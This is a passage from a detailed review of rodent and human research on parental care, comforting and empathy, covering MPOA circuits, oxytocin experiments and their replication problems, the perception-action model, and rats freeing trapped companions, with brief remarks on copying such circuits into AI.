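Pups can be a very strong reward. Female rats will press a lever to get them, and Jamieson and Kohl report that in one type of experiment they pressed more for pups than for cocaine. When virgin mice are learning to retrieve pups, their dopamine neurons fire most when they touch a pup, and fire less as they get better at retrieving. When researchers suppressed these neurons during contact, the mice were worse at retrieving pups afterwards.

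But a virgin female can find a pup's distress calls unpleasant. A mouse that goes to a crying pup might be seeking the reward of contact, trying to stop the noise, or both. So even in mice caring for pups, it is hard to distinguish empathic concern from personal distress.

### How males stop killing pups

Virgin male laboratory mice typically attack pups and often kill them. The usual evolutionary explanation is that a female who loses her litter becomes fertile again sooner, and the male avoids wasting effort on another male's young. After such a male mates and lives with his pregnant partner, he gradually stops attacking pups and starts caring for them, including pups that aren't his.

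A virgin male seems to have a working parental circuit that signals from the nose help suppress. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* reports that pups activate the vomeronasal organ in virgin males but not in fathers, and that virgin males are less likely to kill pups if researchers destroy the organ. According to Jamieson and Kohl, these males also begin to care for pups.

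Ito, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic plasticity in the medial preoptic area of male mice encodes social experiences*, looked for the change in the connection from the medial amygdala to the MPOA. In brain slices, they stimulated the amygdala cells' endings with light and measured the response of single MPOA neurons. Inhibition outweighed excitation in 10 of 12 neurons from virgin males, but in only 3 of 14 from males that had mated and lived with a pregnant partner but had not yet met any pups. The samples are small, from four and three animals respectively, but the difference is large.

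When the team used light to suppress this inhibitory connection in living males, fewer of them behaved aggressively toward pups. The amygdala cells were about equally active in males that attacked pups and males that cared for them. This suggests that a male's experience changes how strongly the signal suppresses his MPOA more than it changes the signal itself.

Neither mating alone nor living with a pregnant female alone weakened the inhibition. But some males that had mated without staying with their partner became parental over four days of meeting pups, so weaker inhibition is probably not the only way a male can become parental.

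Some cells in the BNST promote attacks on pups. These cells and the care-promoting cells of the MPOA inhibit each other, so whichever group is more active tends to silence the other. Jamieson and Kohl describe reproductive state as tipping this balance. *Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons* reports that another type of preoptic cell also influences whether males care for pups. Males of some other species don't follow the laboratory mouse's pattern. Neuroscience News describes a 2026 study of African striped mice, in which some males lick pups and keep them warm while others ignore or attack them. In these mice too, meeting a pup made MPOA neurons significantly more active.

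A male mouse can kill a helpless pup and, a few weeks later, groom another of the same kind. He is sensitive to the pup's cues both times. This does not fit easily with the simplest version of the parental account, in which signs of helplessness trigger care.

### The same neurons and a stressed adult

Weizhe Hong's laboratory at UCLA, which also ran the experiment on stressed male mice and touch, directly tested the link between parenting and comforting. Fangmiao Sun, Hong and their colleagues published the results in *Nature* in March 2026. According to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*, they first compared individual mice and found that those that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. General sociability did not explain this.

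Meeting a stressed adult activated neurons in the MPOA. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers*, raising MPOA activity increases grooming of stressed adults and lowering it reduces that grooming. Some of the cells active in comforting are also active in parenting.

Partial overlap is weak evidence by itself. If each behavior activated a random tenth of the cells in the region, about one percent of the cells would be active in both by chance. A stronger test is whether mice need the parenting cells to comfort an adult. To find out, the researchers tagged the neurons that were active while mice interacted with pups, then silenced those neurons while the mice were with stressed adults. The mice groomed the adults less. Silencing the neurons tagged during comforting also reduced the grooming of pups.

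The researchers also found that a connection from the MPOA to the VTA controls both behaviors, and that both come with dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. According to the abstract of a talk by Sun at Peking University, both behaviors "require" this release, but according to the published abstract they only "are associated with" it. The weaker wording is safer to rely on. If dopamine merely accompanies grooming, it could be a result of the contact rather than a reason for it.

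These experiments are hard to reconcile with those of Kohl and colleagues, who saw very little activity in galanin neurons when mice interacted with adults. Activating the connection from those neurons to the VTA also didn't change how mice behaved toward adult intruders. There are at least two possible explanations. The adults in the earlier experiments were not stressed, so the mice had no reason to comfort them. Galanin neurons are also only one of several overlapping types in the MPOA, so the cells that respond to a stressed adult may belong partly to another type. Recording from galanin neurons while a mouse meets a stressed cagemate would distinguish these explanations.

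The medial amygdala is the most likely route by which signals about an adult's stress reach a circuit tuned to pups. Sun's talk abstract reports that activity there reflects the state of a mouse's companion and regulates how the mouse responds. The medial amygdala also passes information about pups to the MPOA, so information about an adult's stress could follow the same path.

### What shared neurons can and can't establish

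The UCLA experiments are strong evidence that parenting and comforting share a mechanism in mice. The parental account had predicted this. If silencing the parenting neurons had not affected comforting, the result would have been evidence against Preston's claim of a shared mechanism.

The shared neurons might control the movements of grooming rather than care itself. The abstract reports a change in grooming in both directions of the silencing experiment, and a mouse licks a pup and a stressed adult with many of the same movements. The connection to the VTA is some evidence against this objection. In Kohl and colleagues' experiments, that connection affected how hard mice worked to reach pups but not how they groomed them, while the connection to the periaqueductal gray affected grooming but not effort. A test in which mice had to climb a barrier to reach a stressed adult would help determine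 which explanation is right.

UCLA Health presents the study as the first direct neural evidence that the drive to help others may have originated in parental care. The study supports that idea but can't show which behavior came first. The mice have both behaviors now, and the same overlap would exist if an older system for approaching companions had later taken on the care of young. The MPOA also isn't devoted to parenting. Jamieson and Kohl note that one large group of its neurons also contributes to mating and to torpor, a state in which a mouse saves energy by letting its body temperature fall. One could argue from overlap alone that comforting evolved from mating. Zebrafish are another reason for caution, because their preoptic oxytocin cells take part in catching fear from other fish even though zebrafish never tend their young.

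The experiments also don't show what a mouse feels when it grooms a stressed cagemate. The virgin males that climbed over the barrier to attack pups show that activity in a connection from the MPOA to the VTA can raise an animal's motivation without making it benevolent. Comforting has a kinder outcome, but the mouse could still be seeking contact because contact is rewarding. The vasopressin circuit that Geng and colleagues traced also leads to the VTA, so two sets of experiments now connect comforting with reward, but neither connects it with concern for the other mouse.

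### Rescuing pups across water

A mouse gives up almost nothing by grooming a cagemate. Researchers who doubt that rodents help for the other's sake have suggested that the helper may be trying to quiet an alarming companion or preparing for a threat to itself. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice* that a good test of altruism should require the helper to accept a measurable hardship it would otherwise avoid.

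Mice dislike entering water, so the team put a shallow pool between the nest and three pups. They tested ten mothers and ten virgin females with the pool empty, then with 3 mm of water, then with 20 mm. The virgins had lived with a mother since her pregnancy, and the team had checked beforehand that these females would retrieve pups. None was related to the pups she rescued.

Mothers and virgins performed similarly when the pool was empty, but the virgins did better as the water rose, although the team had expected the mothers to. At 20 mm, the virgins scored significantly higher on a scale that ran from ignoring the pups to gathering them all in the nest and crouching over them. The groups differed much less in outright success, with six virgins and five mothers carrying pups back across the deepest water. The mothers were more skillful, though, approaching the pups fewer times before picking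 them up.

Mothers avoided the water more than virgins did, even with no pups on the other side. Prokofeva and colleagues suggest that lactation may make a mouse more careful about getting wet, perhaps to save energy. So the result probably doesn't mean that virgins care more about pups, because a mouse's willingness to cross also depends on how much she dislikes the water.

The researchers then made the task more like experiments in which rats free a trapped companion. They trained virgin female mice to open paper-lidded plastic tubes containing pups, again on the far side of a pool. They compared brain activity in four mice that opened both tubes and three that opened neither. Their first analysis found more activity in rescuers in part of the preoptic area and in the anterior cingulate cortex, among other regions. A stricter analysis, which corrected for testing many regions and for counting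 both halves of each brain, left significant differences in only two regions, both in the brainstem. Seven animals are too few to show much about which parts of the brain a mouse needs for a rescue.

Even a larger version of the experiment would only partly answer whether the behavior is altruistic. Prokofeva and colleagues define altruism as behavior that benefits another to the performer's disadvantage. By that definition, a virgin mouse that wades through water for an unrelated pup is a good candidate. But the definition doesn't cover motive, and a female rat will also work hard for a pup because she finds it rewarding. A mouse that accepts hardship to reach a pup must want something badly, but that could be the pup's safety or the pup itself. And since the researchers used only pups, the experiment can't show whether a mouse would do the same for an adult. The researchers also acknowledge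 that it can't reconstruct the order in which these behaviors evolved.

### From mice to human parents

The evidence that other mammals use the same circuit is stronger for parenting than for comforting. Damage to the MPOA disrupts parental care in marmosets as well as in rodents and sheep. Marmosets were also among the species that gave the most food to others in Burkart's board test. Suppressing the MPOA in marmosets and then giving them that test would show whether generosity depends on the same region in an animal much more closely related to humans than mice are.

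The case in mice rests on experiments on particular cells. Researchers can't do these in people, so they rely mostly on brain scans. According to Jamieson and Kohl, human imaging studies show that signals from infants activate the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. This fits the rodent work, in which dopamine in the same region helps make pups rewarding, but it is modest evidence because the ventral striatum also responds to food and money. Each point in a typical scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and the human preoptic area is small and deep in the brain. A scan could therefore show that a crying baby and a distressed friend activate the same region without showing that they activate the same cells.

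Some researchers are already applying the mouse results to people. In a University of Otago statement, Michael Perkinson, one of the researchers who studied the prolactin-sensitive neurons, said he hopes the work will reduce the stigma on parents who struggle to bond with their babies, because it "points to a brain pathway that isn't switching on as expected". This explanation may turn out to be right, but so far the evidence that this pathway drives parental motivation comes from mice.

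## What oxytocin does and does not do

Oxytocin is more famous than prolactin, and people often call it the "love hormone". It plays a part in birth, nursing, pair bonds and parenting, but experiments don't support the idea that it produces care wherever the brain releases it. If it did, the parental-care account would have a simple chemical link between tending pups and comforting adults, and engineers who wanted to copy that link would know which signal to imitate.

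### How oxytocin acts on neurons

Two clusters of cells in the hypothalamus, the paraventricular nucleus (PVN) and the supraoptic nucleus, make oxytocin. These cells release some of it into the blood through the pituitary gland, where it helps the uterus contract and the breasts release milk. They also release some inside the brain, through fibers that reach the amygdala, the nucleus accumbens and parts of the cortex. Little of the oxytocin in the blood crosses into the brain, so a rise in one doesn't guarantee a rise in the other.

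Most neurotransmitters cross a tiny gap to a neighboring cell and disappear within milliseconds. Oxytocin spreads further and lasts longer, so its effect depends heavily on which cells have receptors for it. It changes how strongly many of those cells respond to their other inputs.

The clearest example comes from Marlin, Mitre and colleagues (2015), in *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition*. They found oxytocin receptors on roughly 30–40% of the cells in two common classes of inhibitory neuron in the auditory cortex of female mice. When they added oxytocin to slices of this tissue, the inhibitory currents reaching nearby neurons shrank to 78% of their usual size. A drug that blocks the receptor prevented the change. So oxytocin's immediate effect here is to weaken inhibition, which lets sounds influence the cortex more.

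Oxytocin has a similar effect on smell. *Oxytocinergic Feedback Circuitries* describes an experiment in which oxytocin released in the olfactory cortex made responses to the odors of other animals stand out more from background activity. Animals without oxytocin receptors in that region could not recognize individuals they had met.

### Learning to answer a pup's call

Marlin and colleagues chose virgin female mice that did not retrieve pups and housed most of them with a mother and her litter. They injected some with oxytocin and used light to activate the oxytocin neurons of others. They then repeated the experiment, delivering oxytocin or triggering its release with light only in the left auditory cortex.

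| Virgin females that began retrieving | Oxytocin | Light-triggered release | Saline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housed with a mother, within 12 hours | 20 of 36 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 27 |
| The same, treated only in the left auditory cortex | 12 of 16 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 11 |
| Housed alone, within 6 days | 9 of 19 | not tested | 2 of 16 |

Oxytocin made virgin mice start retrieving pups sooner, but it didn't make them better at it than other mice that had learned. Many of the untreated virgins that lived with a mother also began retrieving after two days or more, and were then about as fast and reliable as mothers.

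To find out what had changed, the researchers recorded from neurons in anesthetized mice. Pup calls triggered stronger and more precisely timed firing in mothers and experienced virgins than in inexperienced virgins. The calls produced about the same amount of excitation in all three groups, but inhibition matched it more closely in the first two. Across different calls, the correlation between excitation and inhibition was 0.67 in mothers and 0.62 in experienced virgins, but −0.13 in inexperienced virgins, whose neurons therefore responded erratically. When the researchers played calls to inexperienced virgins while supplying oxytocin, excitation and inhibition became better matched and stayed that way for hours.

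This would explain why oxytocin seems to matter most at the beginning. Drugs that block its receptor in the left auditory cortex had no significant effect on mice that already retrieved pups. Retrieval success fell from 96% to 80% with one drug and from 100% to 87% with another, but every mouse still retrieved. Since the second drug was tested in only three mice, a small continuing role is possible.

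The oxytocin has to arrive while the mouse is hearing pups. According to *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, pup calls alone didn't activate the PVN in virgin mice, but particular experiences of living with a mother did, at times when abandoned pups would have been calling. Living with a mother therefore paired oxytocin with pup calls, as Marlin and colleagues had done artificially.

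Steven Byrnes, who hopes to copy human social instincts into AI, doubts that the auditory cortex is central to them. In *on oxytocin sensitive neurons in auditory cortex*, he argues that oxytocin makes a mother more attentive to sounds in general. The cells with the receptors he considers connect only to their neighbors, so they can't send a message about pups to the hypothalamus. A mother guarding a nest also has more reason than a solitary mouse to investigate a faint noise. On this view, the auditory cortex helps a mouse notice a call, and circuits elsewhere make her respond.

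In Marlin and colleagues' recordings, pure tones produced similar firing in all three groups, which is some evidence against the claim that the effect is general. But the mice were anesthetized and weren't paying attention to anything, so the recordings can't show what oxytocin does for attention in awake mice.

Byrnes also criticizes the statistics. Counting only whether a mouse began retrieving within 12 hours discards information about when it began, and he suspects the researchers chose that cutoff after seeing the data. A later experiment partly addresses his criticism. *Optopharmacological tools for precise spatiotemporal control of oxytocin signaling* used a form of oxytocin that stays inactive until light releases it, and again found more retrieval within 12 hours when the light was on.

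### Prairie voles comforting their partners

Comforting an adult is a different behavior from retrieving a pup. The best-known experiment on oxytocin and comforting, published in 2016 by a team at Emory University, used prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together. The team separated two voles that lived together and gave one of them five mild foot shocks, each with a tone, over 24 minutes. The other vole saw none of this. When the two met again, the unshocked vole groomed its stressed companion sooner and for longer than after a separation without shocks.

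The grooming seemed to help the stressed voles. Those that rested alone were more anxious afterwards than unstressed voles, but those that spent the same few minutes with their companion were not. Observers also became somewhat stressed themselves. When a clear, perforated barrier separated them from their companions, the stress hormone levels of observer and companion were closely correlated (R² = 0.82 in nine pairs).

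Meadow voles, a closely related species, didn't groom a stressed companion any more than an unstressed one. They mate promiscuously, and only the mother cares for the young, for a comparatively short time. Their lack of extra grooming is what we would expect from Hrdy's argument about shared infant care. But the two species also differ in whether they form pairs, and comparing only two species can't show which difference explains the grooming.

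The team then injected a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain. The voles still groomed their companions a normal amount but no longer groomed stressed ones more. Injecting the drug into only the anterior cingulate cortex also eliminated the extra grooming, in a comparison of eight treated voles with seven controls. Injecting it into the adjacent region had no effect. *A narrative review on oxytocin at the intersection of sleep* treats these results as evidence that oxytocin is critical to empathy-like behavior. According to *Role of oxytocin in the control of stress and food intake*, comforting in mandarin voles, an Asian species, also depends on oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex.

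These experiments are good evidence that voles need oxytocin at the time they comfort a companion, and not just during earlier learning. They don't establish what oxytocin contributes. Without it, a vole might not notice that its companion is stressed, might notice but not be upset, or might be upset but do nothing.

Oxytocin is not the only chemical that comforting needs in the anterior cingulate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Dorsal raphe nucleus to anterior cingulate cortex 5-HTergic neural circuit modulates consolation*, used light to suppress serotonin release there in mandarin voles, and these voles too spent less time grooming a stressed companion. A chemical can be necessary for comforting without carrying the signal for it. In laboratory mice, the comforting circuit that Geng and colleagues traced uses vasopressin, which *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into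 caregiving* describes as acting through its own receptor, V1a.

### Voles without the receptor

For decades, researchers had found that blocking oxytocin receptors stopped prairie voles from forming pairs. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023), Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues tested this by using gene editing to create three lines of voles without a working receptor. They confirmed that a chemical that normally attaches to the receptor no longer did so anywhere they looked in the brain.

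Male and female voles of all three lines still bonded, spending more time huddling with their mate than with a stranger after a week together. As parents, they stayed in the nest and touched their pups as much as normal voles did. The clearest deficit was in feeding the young. Mothers without the receptor raised fewer pups to weaning, and those pups weighed less, probably because they got less milk. In mice, the same deletion stops the release of milk completely, and every pup dies within a day.

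Drugs that block the oxytocin receptor stop voles from pair bonding, but deleting the receptor doesn't. Berendzen and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The drugs may also affect other receptors. Voles that have never had the receptor may develop other ways to bond, although the researchers found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin. Oxytocin can also act on the V1a receptor, which these voles still had. Deleting the receptor in adults, one brain region at a time, would distinguish some of these possibilities.

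*Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* reports that female voles without the oxytocin receptor were less friendly toward unfamiliar males at first, and that their nucleus accumbens was less active while they investigated these males. The females still grew more affectionate toward a partner. Males without the receptor were friendlier than usual to unfamiliar females. The receptor therefore seems to affect how voles treat strangers, differently in each sex, without being necessary for attachment.

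Berendzen and colleagues didn't test comforting. Their result casts some doubt on the Emory experiment, which relied on the same kind of drug, but doesn't overturn it. The obvious next step is to run the Emory team's test on voles without the receptor.

### The rats that opened the door

Opening a trap takes more deliberate effort than grooming a companion, which mice and voles do every day. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior*, Hazani, Breton and colleagues (2025) put one rat in a transparent tube with a weighted door that its cagemate could open from the outside. Without training, 14 of 32 free rats learned to open the door over 12 days and did so consistently.

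The rats that freed a cagemate had interacted more with their cagemates before the experiment began. They also had 2.6 times as much messenger RNA for the oxytocin receptor in the nucleus accumbens as the rats that didn't help, but about the same amount in the anterior insula. Since the researchers took the tissue after the experiment, days of freeing a cagemate could have raised the receptor's production, rather than higher production leading the rats to help.

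To test cause and effect, the researchers suppressed oxytocin neurons in the PVN of six rats and compared them with six controls. This time the trapped rats were strangers of the same strain. Two of the six treated rats became regular helpers, compared with four of the six controls, but the difference was not significant. In a separate test, however, the treated rats interacted significantly less with the other rat.

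Hazani and colleagues conclude that helping doesn't rely solely on oxytocin. That may be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Four of the six controls helped. Even if none of the treated rats had, a two-sided Fisher's exact test would have given a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The result is consistent with either a large effect on helping or none. The treatment also didn't affect the oxytocin cells of the supraoptic nucleus.

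### Oxytocin and hostility

Virgin mandarin voles of both sexes sometimes kill pups. *A fine line between attack and care* (Rigney, 2024) describes experiments at Shaanxi Normal University that altered the activity of the voles' oxytocin neurons. Stimulating the neurons made caring males approach and retrieve pups sooner, but didn't affect caring females, which may already have had nearly as much oxytocin activity as they could use. In voles of either sex that attacked pups, stimulation delayed the attacks and suppression promoted them. Oxytocin release in the prefrontal cortex rose during care and fell during attacks.

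Rigney concludes that oxytocin acts as a switch that can promote both nurturing and aggression. This overstates the evidence that it promotes aggression, because attacks increased when researchers suppressed the oxytocin neurons, not when they stimulated them. These results fit better with oxytocin restraining infanticide.

The evidence on maternal aggression is more mixed. A nursing rat will attack an intruder that comes near her nest. In 2005, Oliver Bosch, Inga Neumann and colleagues found that more aggressive mothers released more oxytocin in the PVN and the central amygdala during an attack. Blocking the oxytocin receptor in either place made highly anxious mothers less aggressive. Yet in another experiment that year, rats attacked less after researchers injected oxytocin into the central amygdala. The effect probably depends on the individual as well as the dose and location. Defending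 a nest is part of caring for young, so we might expect a hormone that supports maternal care to support some violence too.

Attachment can be exclusive without being hostile. The prairie voles in the Emory experiment comforted mates, siblings and familiar cagemates, but not strangers. Bonded prairie voles also attack strangers, but most of Berendzen and colleagues' voles that lacked the oxytocin receptor did too, so this aggression does not seem to require the receptor.

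The psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues proposed that oxytocin makes people favor their own group. In a 2010 experiment, they divided men into small groups and gave them money that they could keep, share with their group, or spend in a way that helped their group and harmed another. Men who had taken a nasal spray of oxytocin shared more with their own group but did not spend more on harming the other group. In 2011, the team reported that oxytocin also made Dutch men favor Dutch people over Germans and Arabs in several tasks. Chen, Kumsta and Heinrichs replied that the results mostly showed warmth toward the in-group, with little sign of hostility to outsiders. The difference matters to outsiders, though favoritism can disadvantage them even without hostility. The experiments also used only men and have the general weaknesses of nasal-spray research.

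### Nasal sprays

Oxytocin spray became popular after 2005, when Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues used it in an investment game. One player could hand money to another, who received three times as much and could return some of it or nothing. Of the 29 men who took oxytocin, 13 handed over everything they could, compared with 6 of the 29 who took a placebo. Hundreds of studies of oxytocin and social behavior followed.

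Most of these oxytocin studies were too small. In 2016, Hasse Walum, Irwin Waldman and Larry Young estimated that a typical study in healthy people had a statistical power of 16%, so it would detect a real effect of plausible size about one time in six. Suppose researchers run 1,000 such studies, and the effect is real in 250 of them. They would detect about 40 of the real effects and get about 38 false positives from the other 750 studies at the usual 5% threshold. Nearly half of the positive results would then be false, even if journals published everything.

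The published research leaves out studies that researchers never submitted or that journals rejected. In 2016, Anthony Lane and colleagues in Belgium, whose own early studies had suggested that oxytocin increased trust, reexamined eight studies their laboratory had run on 453 people. They found no overall effect.

Larger tests have mostly been disappointing. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck, Fehr and colleagues repeated the investment game with 677 people, after registering their plans in advance, and found no overall effect on trust. They saw a hint of an effect in people who were not very trusting, but only in an exploratory analysis. In 2021, Linmarie Sikich and colleagues reported a trial in 290 autistic children and teenagers. After 24 weeks, social functioning had improved almost equally in those who took oxytocin and those who took a placebo.

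It is also unclear how much of the oxytocin spray reaches the brain, since most of it ends up in the blood or the gut. *Role of oxytocin in the control of stress and food intake* cites evidence that the spray lowers activity in the amygdala and helps people unlearn a fear. If so, the spray has some effect, though oxytocin acting on the rest of the body could contribute to it.

So the spray experiments provide little evidence that oxytocin makes people care more. They are only modest evidence against the idea, because a spray that had no effect might not have delivered enough oxytocin to the right neurons. Trust is also a poor measure of empathy, because a player who hands over money in an investment game may just expect a good return.

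### A signal of care or a change of emphasis

If care depended on oxytocin alone, adding oxytocin should produce care in most circumstances and removing it should abolish care. But removing it has not abolished parenting in voles. In people, adding oxytocin has not produced care in most circumstances, as far as the sprays can test this. It also had no effect on female mandarin voles that were already caring for pups.

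The main alternative is that oxytocin changes how much social cues count. Suppose an animal's response to a cue is g × w × s, where s is the strength of the cue, w is what the animal is disposed to do about it (positive for care, negative for attack), and g is the emphasis that oxytocin adjusts. This fits the mice whose auditory neurons came to respond reliably to pup calls and the zebrafish that did not catch one another's fear without oxytocin. It would also explain why oxytocin's effects vary so much with the animal and the setting. In a related theory, oxytocin adjusts the weight the brain gives to signals from the body.

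But oxytocin can't only raise g. If it did, stimulating the oxytocin neurons of a vole that attacks pups should make it attack more, but it attacked less. Oxytocin must therefore also change w, or else strengthen some pathways and not others, such as those from a pup's cries to retrieval. Its effects seem to have evolved to favor care, at least toward young. But it still depends on circuits elsewhere to recognize a pup and produce the behavior needed to look after it.

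Circuit copying would be much easier if oxytocin were itself a signal for care, because engineers could build an equivalent and turn it up. If oxytocin mainly adjusts emphasis, they would first have to build what it acts on, including detectors for distress and a motive to relieve it. An AI that gave extra weight to signs of human emotion without that motive might become better at reading people but no kinder to them. Byrnes similarly concluded that the oxytocin-sensitive neurons in the auditory cortex were not important to explaining human social instincts.

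## Sharing another's state: the perception-action model

Oxytocin can make a companion's distress more noticeable, but an animal still needs some way to recognize distress. In 2002, Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed that animals recognize it using their own emotional states. According to their perception-action model, seeing or hearing another in pain activates some of the same patterns in an animal's brain as being in pain itself. The model came out eleven years before Preston's detailed account of helping as an extension of parental care and doesn't depend on it.

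### The steps from seeing to helping

Preston and de Waal set out the model in *Empathy* (2002). The hiker whose friend breaks an ankle would go through it like this:

1. She attends to her friend. If she is absorbed in the map, the process doesn't start. She is more likely to attend to someone she depends on.
2. Perceiving his state activates her own representations of that state, of the situation and of him. A representation here is a pattern of activity across many neurons that recurs whenever she meets the same thing. Her own past injuries have shaped her pattern for pain.
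3. These representations prepare or produce the bodily responses that go with them. Her heart pounds and she winces.
4. She regulates the response and acts. Her prefrontal cortex can suppress the wince, and she can look away if the sight is too much for her. She can also fetch the splint.

Preston and de Waal call the middle steps automatic, meaning that they need no conscious effort, though they can be stopped. Newborns who cry when they hear another baby cry have little ability to hold back. Adults have more, though their bodies may still react when their faces show no reaction.

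The model allows for responses that match another's state, such as the hiker's wince, and responses that address it, such as the splint. Preston and de Waal expected matching responses to appear earlier in life and to need less learning. They also cited evidence that people's hearts slow when they feel concern for someone in distress. So by the time someone is ready to help, their bodily state may no longer match the sufferer's.

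They use "empathy" for every process that works this way, from emotional contagion to deliberately imagining another's situation. Such a broad theory is hard to refute as a whole, so researchers have mostly tested its parts.

### Familiarity, similarity and past experience

If we understand others through our own representations, we should respond more strongly to those who resemble us, because our representations fit them better. We should also respond more to those we know well, and to troubles we have had ourselves.

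Some of the evidence was already decades old by 2002. In 1959, the psychologist Russell Church reported that rats pressing a bar for food slowed down when another rat received electric shocks. Rats that had never been shocked soon stopped reacting. Rats that had been shocked reacted more, and those shocked at the same time as another rat reacted most. In 1964, Jules Masserman and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys two chains to pull for food, then arranged for the chain that delivered more food to shock another monkey as well. Two-thirds of the monkeys came to prefer the other chain, which delivered half as much. One monkey stopped pulling either chain for 5 days, and another for 12. This self-denial was more common in monkeys that had been shocked themselves or that knew the other monkey.

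Simple conditioning could explain much of this. A rat that has heard squeals just before its own shocks will learn to fear squeals, as it would a bell. Preston and de Waal see conditioning as compatible with their model, because they think learning is one way that representations of self and other become linked. So the effect of past experience can't show whether the rat represents the other's pain as pain or only as a warning, and researchers have to look at the neurons to find out.

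### Neurons that respond to a rat's own pain and another's

Brain scans show activity in the anterior cingulate cortex both when people are in pain and when they see someone else in pain, but the scans can't show whether the same neurons respond each time. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat’s Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, looked for single cells that respond in both cases. Neuroscientists call such cells mirror neurons, a name they first used for cells in monkeys that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it.

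The team implanted electrodes in 17 rats and put them in three situations. Each rat watched another rat get foot shocks. Each also felt a laser heat its own paws or tail, strongly enough to make it pull away. And each heard a frightening but painless tone that it had learned to associate with shocks.

Fifty-nine neurons responded to the other rat's shock. Of these, 28 also responded to the laser, compared with about three expected by chance. Only 3 of those 28 responded to the tone as well, while another 11 responded to the tone but not the laser. Most of the cells that responded to both rats' experiences therefore seemed to be involved in pain, and a smaller number in fear.

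The team also trained a computer program to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the firing of the observer's neurons. Without further training, the program could estimate the strength of the laser on the observer's own skin (the correlation with the true strength was 0.66). A program trained on the laser could not estimate the strength of the other rat's shock when it used all 69 cells in this analysis, but it could when it used only the 11 that responded to both the laser and the shock. So the rat's brain represents its own pain and another rat's pain in a partly shared code, but many of the neurons that respond to its own pain are not part of that code.

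Carrillo and colleagues tested whether the region matters for behavior by injecting the cingulate cortex of six rats with a drug that temporarily silences neurons. When another rat got shocks, these rats froze far less than eight rats given saline. Both groups froze about equally at the frightening tone, so the drug had not simply made the rats unable to freeze or feel fear.

The evidence that the shared cells represent pain in particular is weaker than the evidence that they exist. A laser burn hurts immediately, whereas a tone warns of something to come, so the cells might be responding to urgency rather than to pain. The researchers also played the tone a day after the other tests, by which time they may have lost track of some cells. The drug silenced the whole area, not only the mirror neurons.

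All the observers had received shocks before the tests, because rats without this experience show few clear signs of distress at another's shock. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that when a rat in pain hears itself squeak, its brain links the sound to the pain, so hearing another rat squeak later activates the same pain cells. The recordings fit this explanation, since the cells fired most in the second when the shocked rat was jumping and squeaking. The cells weren't simply detecting squeaks, because they also responded to the laser, which didn't make the rats squeak like this. If the explanation is right, the second step of Preston and de Waal's model depends on learning, and a rat must have been hurt before it can fully register another's pain.

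*Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* argues that observers share a feeling rather than only copying a movement. Rats that freeze more make their observers freeze more, but the two don't freeze at the same moments, and observers don't copy the jumps of a rat that gets a shock. We would expect this if the observer catches a mood that lasts for minutes.

### Freeing a trapped rat

Freezing at another rat's pain does not help that rat. To test whether rats would help, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason introduced in 2011 the test that Hazani and colleagues later used, in which a free rat can open a tube to let out its trapped cagemate. Over twelve days, about 70% of the free rats learned to open the door and then did so regularly. Rats seldom opened a tube that was empty or held a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate, the free rats opened both and usually left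 some of the chocolate for the other rat.

Bartal and her colleagues then varied who was in the tube. Rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of an unfamiliar strain. After a free rat had lived for two weeks with one member of the other strain, it freed strangers of that strain too. Albino rats raised from birth among black-hooded rats freed black-hooded strangers but not albinos. The perception-action model predicts that both familiarity and similarity increase empathy. In these albinos the two conflicted, and the rats helped according to familiarity, perhaps because a rat can't see that it is an albino.

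In 2016, the group tested whether the free rat's own distress drives it to open the door. Rats given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, freed their companions less often. They still opened a tube for chocolate, so the drug hadn't made them too drowsy or clumsy to manage the door. But among undrugged rats, those whose stress hormone rose most on seeing a trapped cagemate later helped least. A rat seems to need some distress to help, but too much makes it less likely to do so.

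Alan Silberberg and colleagues objected in 2014 that the free rat may just want company, since opening the door gives it a companion to play with. Bartal's team had found that rats kept opening the door even when the trapped rat came out into a separate space, but this could be habit if the rats had first learned to open the door when doing so brought contact. In Silberberg's own experiments, the rats' behavior depended heavily on whether release led to contact.

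In 2015, Nobuya Sato and colleagues replaced the tube with a pool of water, which rats dislike. Rats learned to open a door that let a soaked cagemate climb out, but didn't open it when the pool was dry, even though doing so would have given them the same contact with a cagemate. Rats that had previously been soaked learned faster, as the perception-action model predicts. A team that included Silberberg disputed this experiment too, and again concluded that the rats wanted contact.

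The most direct reply comes from Bartal's own laboratory. In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) put a clear, perforated wall in the arena from the first day, so that opening the door always released the trapped rat on the far side. In their first experiment, 5 of 8 rats regularly freed a cagemate, and none of 8 learned to open an empty tube. In the second, 31 of 56 rats became regular openers, with no clear difference between males and females. The more often a rat had opened the door, the more likely it was to open it again, even though the two rats ended up farther apart each time.

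These rats had never learned to expect contact, so habit can't explain why they opened the door. Fewer of them helped than in the 2011 experiment, which suggests that company is part of the attraction for some rats. The free rat could still see and smell its companion through the wall, but it could already do that before opening the door.

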